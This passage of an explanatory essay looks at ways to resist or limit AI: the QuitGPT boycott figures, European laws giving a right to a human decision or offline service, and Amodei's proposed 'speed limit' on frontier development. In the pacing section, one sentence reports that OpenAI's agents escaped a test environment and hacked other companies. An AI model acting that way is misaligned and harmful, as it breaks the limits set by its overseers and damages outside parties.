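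The organisers later gave more figures in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the whistleblower support group Psst.org, which did not verify them. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports independent data on the app from the market research company Sensor Tower.

| Measure | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| People who joined on social media or through the petition | 4.5 million | Organisers |
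| Subscriptions cancelled because of the campaign | Over 200,000 | Organisers' estimate |
| Removals of the app on 28 February | Up 295% on the day before | Sensor Tower |
| Monthly users of the app, June 2026 | 1 billion, up 62% in a year | Sensor Tower |

If the organisers' figures are right, about one cancellation followed for every 22 people who joined. At $20 a month, the standard American price, 200,000 subscriptions are worth $48 million a year. The rise in removals means nearly four times as many people deleted the app as on the previous day, but we can't tell how many people that was without knowing how many delete it on a normal day. Growth of 62% to one billion implies that ChatGPT gained around 380 million monthly app users in a year. Even if all 4.5 million supporters had been users and had left for good, they would have offset little more than 1% of that gain.

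Devlin argues that consumers control the spending and can hurt a brand. Judging by these numbers, QuitGPT seems to have embarrassed OpenAI much more than it hurt the company. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reports a loss of market share by June, but people were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini, which may have had little to do with the boycott.

Most people who left ChatGPT probably kept using AI. Claude's monthly users rose by 640% in a year, and after the Pentagon deal it became the most popular free iPhone app. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 chatbot users and found that only 17.6% relied on a single service. QuitGPT's organisers say they are not against AI, and they quote the historian Rutger Bregman's advice that the best boycotts are narrow and easy. QuitGPT was easy to join because people could cancel ChatGPT and open a rival immediately.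 A boycott of all AI would offer no such substitute, and its supporters would face the same trap as the students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok but didn't want to leave alone.

QuitGPT is better understood as an attempt to change how OpenAI behaves. It wants the company's executives to stop donating to Trump and to political groups funded by big technology companies, and it wants the company to keep its AI out of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It has partly succeeded. OpenAI kept the contract, but after the backlash Sam Altman promised more safeguards against the government using the company's technology to watch Americans. TechSpot considers that these safeguards leave obvious loopholes. Employees were also putting pressure on the company, so the promise can't be credited to the boycott alone.

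This is the best evidence in Vivancos's favour. Someone who has never paid for ChatGPT can't threaten to cancel it, so users have a kind of influence that refusers lack. But they exercised that influence by leaving, which is the opposite of what he recommends. People who had never used ChatGPT could still sign a petition or put pressure on an institution that pays for it. At the University of Edinburgh, for example, 500 people have asked the university to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year.

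### A legal right to a person

A boycott needs many people to join and keep taking part. A law can protect a small minority of refusers even if everyone else uses AI, provided enough of the others will vote for it. Europe has several such laws, which protect different things.

The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal consequences for them or affect them about as seriously. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where another law permits it with suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

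The job applicant whom software rejected along with 849 others could use this rule, and the employer would have to show that one of the exceptions applied. The employer could avoid the rule by having someone review every application, which would take about seven hours at 30 seconds each. European regulators hold that a person who merely approves whatever the software proposes doesn't count as a reviewer. But a rejected applicant can't easily prove that the reviewer did only that, and she may not even know that software ranked her.

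In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Before that, lenders could argue that the agency only produced a score and that a person at the bank made the decision. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 so that a company could use an automated decision for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The change can't take effect unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve it.

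Article 22 limits exposure only to AI that decides alone. It doesn't help someone who wants to do without a computer. A Brussels regional law from January 2024 does, by requiring public offices to keep alternatives to their online services, including a counter, a telephone line and the post. Campaigners objected to an exception for alternatives that would be a disproportionate burden. Voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva went further in principle in 2023, when 94% of them approved a constitutional right to digital integrity, which includes a right to a life offline. However, that right doesn't by itself set practical requirements, such as when an office must be open.

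Rules about public offices are harder to apply to private companies. In December 2025, Spain passed a customer service law that lets callers to large companies ask for a human. The companies have to answer 95% of these requests within three minutes, on average. The law gave them a year to adapt, so it has hardly had time to show results. Klarna has voluntarily promised its customers much the same thing, but a company can drop such a promise when costs rise.

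The rights in Brussels and Spain protect people's choice not to use AI, at least when they deal with an office or a company, but these rights could weaken without anyone repealing them. If a counter costs €200,000 a year and 20,000 people visit it, each visit costs €10. If all but 2,000 of them move to the app, each visit costs €100, and officials will be tempted to cut the counter's opening hours. A useful right would therefore have to require a counter and also specify its opening hours and waiting times, as Spain's three-minute standard does for waiting.

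These laws also can't stop people who use AI from gaining an advantage over those who refuse it. A customer who uses an AI agent may find a cheaper flight, and an employee who uses one may get more done. A person with a legal right to be served at a counter may therefore still pay more and earn less than a neighbour who uses AI.

### Slowing down development itself

Some of the people who build AI want to control how quickly companies make more powerful systems. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a mechanism for the world to pause development together, according to Axios. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

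A week later, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller firms, and by the next day there were more than 1,200. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. As in Arrow and Fisher's argument about wilderness, they wanted to preserve an option before it disappeared.

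Dario Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further in September and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). That month a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. The companies face a prisoner's dilemma, so each is more likely to slow down if it can check that its rivals have too. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, in which they agreed to police themselves.

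Amodei evidently didn't think that was enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a law with five parts:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models;
- their models would have to undergo testing and audits;
- evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees;
- a speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without restraint;
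- the authorities would be able to control the overall pace of development.

The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The government could also block the training or release of a model. Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

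The faster AI development becomes, the more the length of the wait matters. The table shows how many new models a company could build in a year if it used each one to build the next and did nothing during the wait.

| Time needed to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
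| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

Today a 14-day wait would hardly slow a company that needs months to develop each model. But if AI shortened development to a week, the 90-day rule would limit the company to about four models a year, while the 14-day rule would allow 17. The actual effect would be smaller, because companies would keep working with their older models during the wait and might make each new model a bigger step forward.

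David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry or its largest members get the government to write rules that favour them. Sacks argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large companies can absorb. If they cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue on them, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. He is especially concerned about firms that make many small, specialised models, because each model might need its own paperwork.

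How much this matters depends on which models the law would cover. Amodei's outline is for the most advanced AI, so a law could exempt small models and avoid much of the burden. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, because people can download and alter them. A broad exemption would protect start-ups but would not address that risk.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points. These positions count somewhat against the charge of capture, since a company that wanted only rules that suited it would try to get rid of state laws and lawsuits. But Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety while racing towards superintelligence encourages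 others to race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. A rule can be good even if it benefits the company that proposed it, so a better test is who would enforce the rule and whether they could say no to Anthropic.

This plan would not make chatbots easier to avoid. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. The plan concerns the terms on which AI is developed, and it could limit everyone's exposure to systems that don't exist yet. If Christiano is roughly right about the danger of an AI takeover, limiting that exposure would protect a person's freedom more than access to a bank counter would.

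So far it is only a proposal. In September PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the companies' warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington". At the beginning of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Eleven weeks is a short time for Congress, so this may change. Still, the delay is some evidence against the idea that influence goes to whoever adopts AI first. The people who build AI should then have had the most influence, but they were still waiting for a law when New York's parents, who wanted less AI in the classroom, already had a rule in force.
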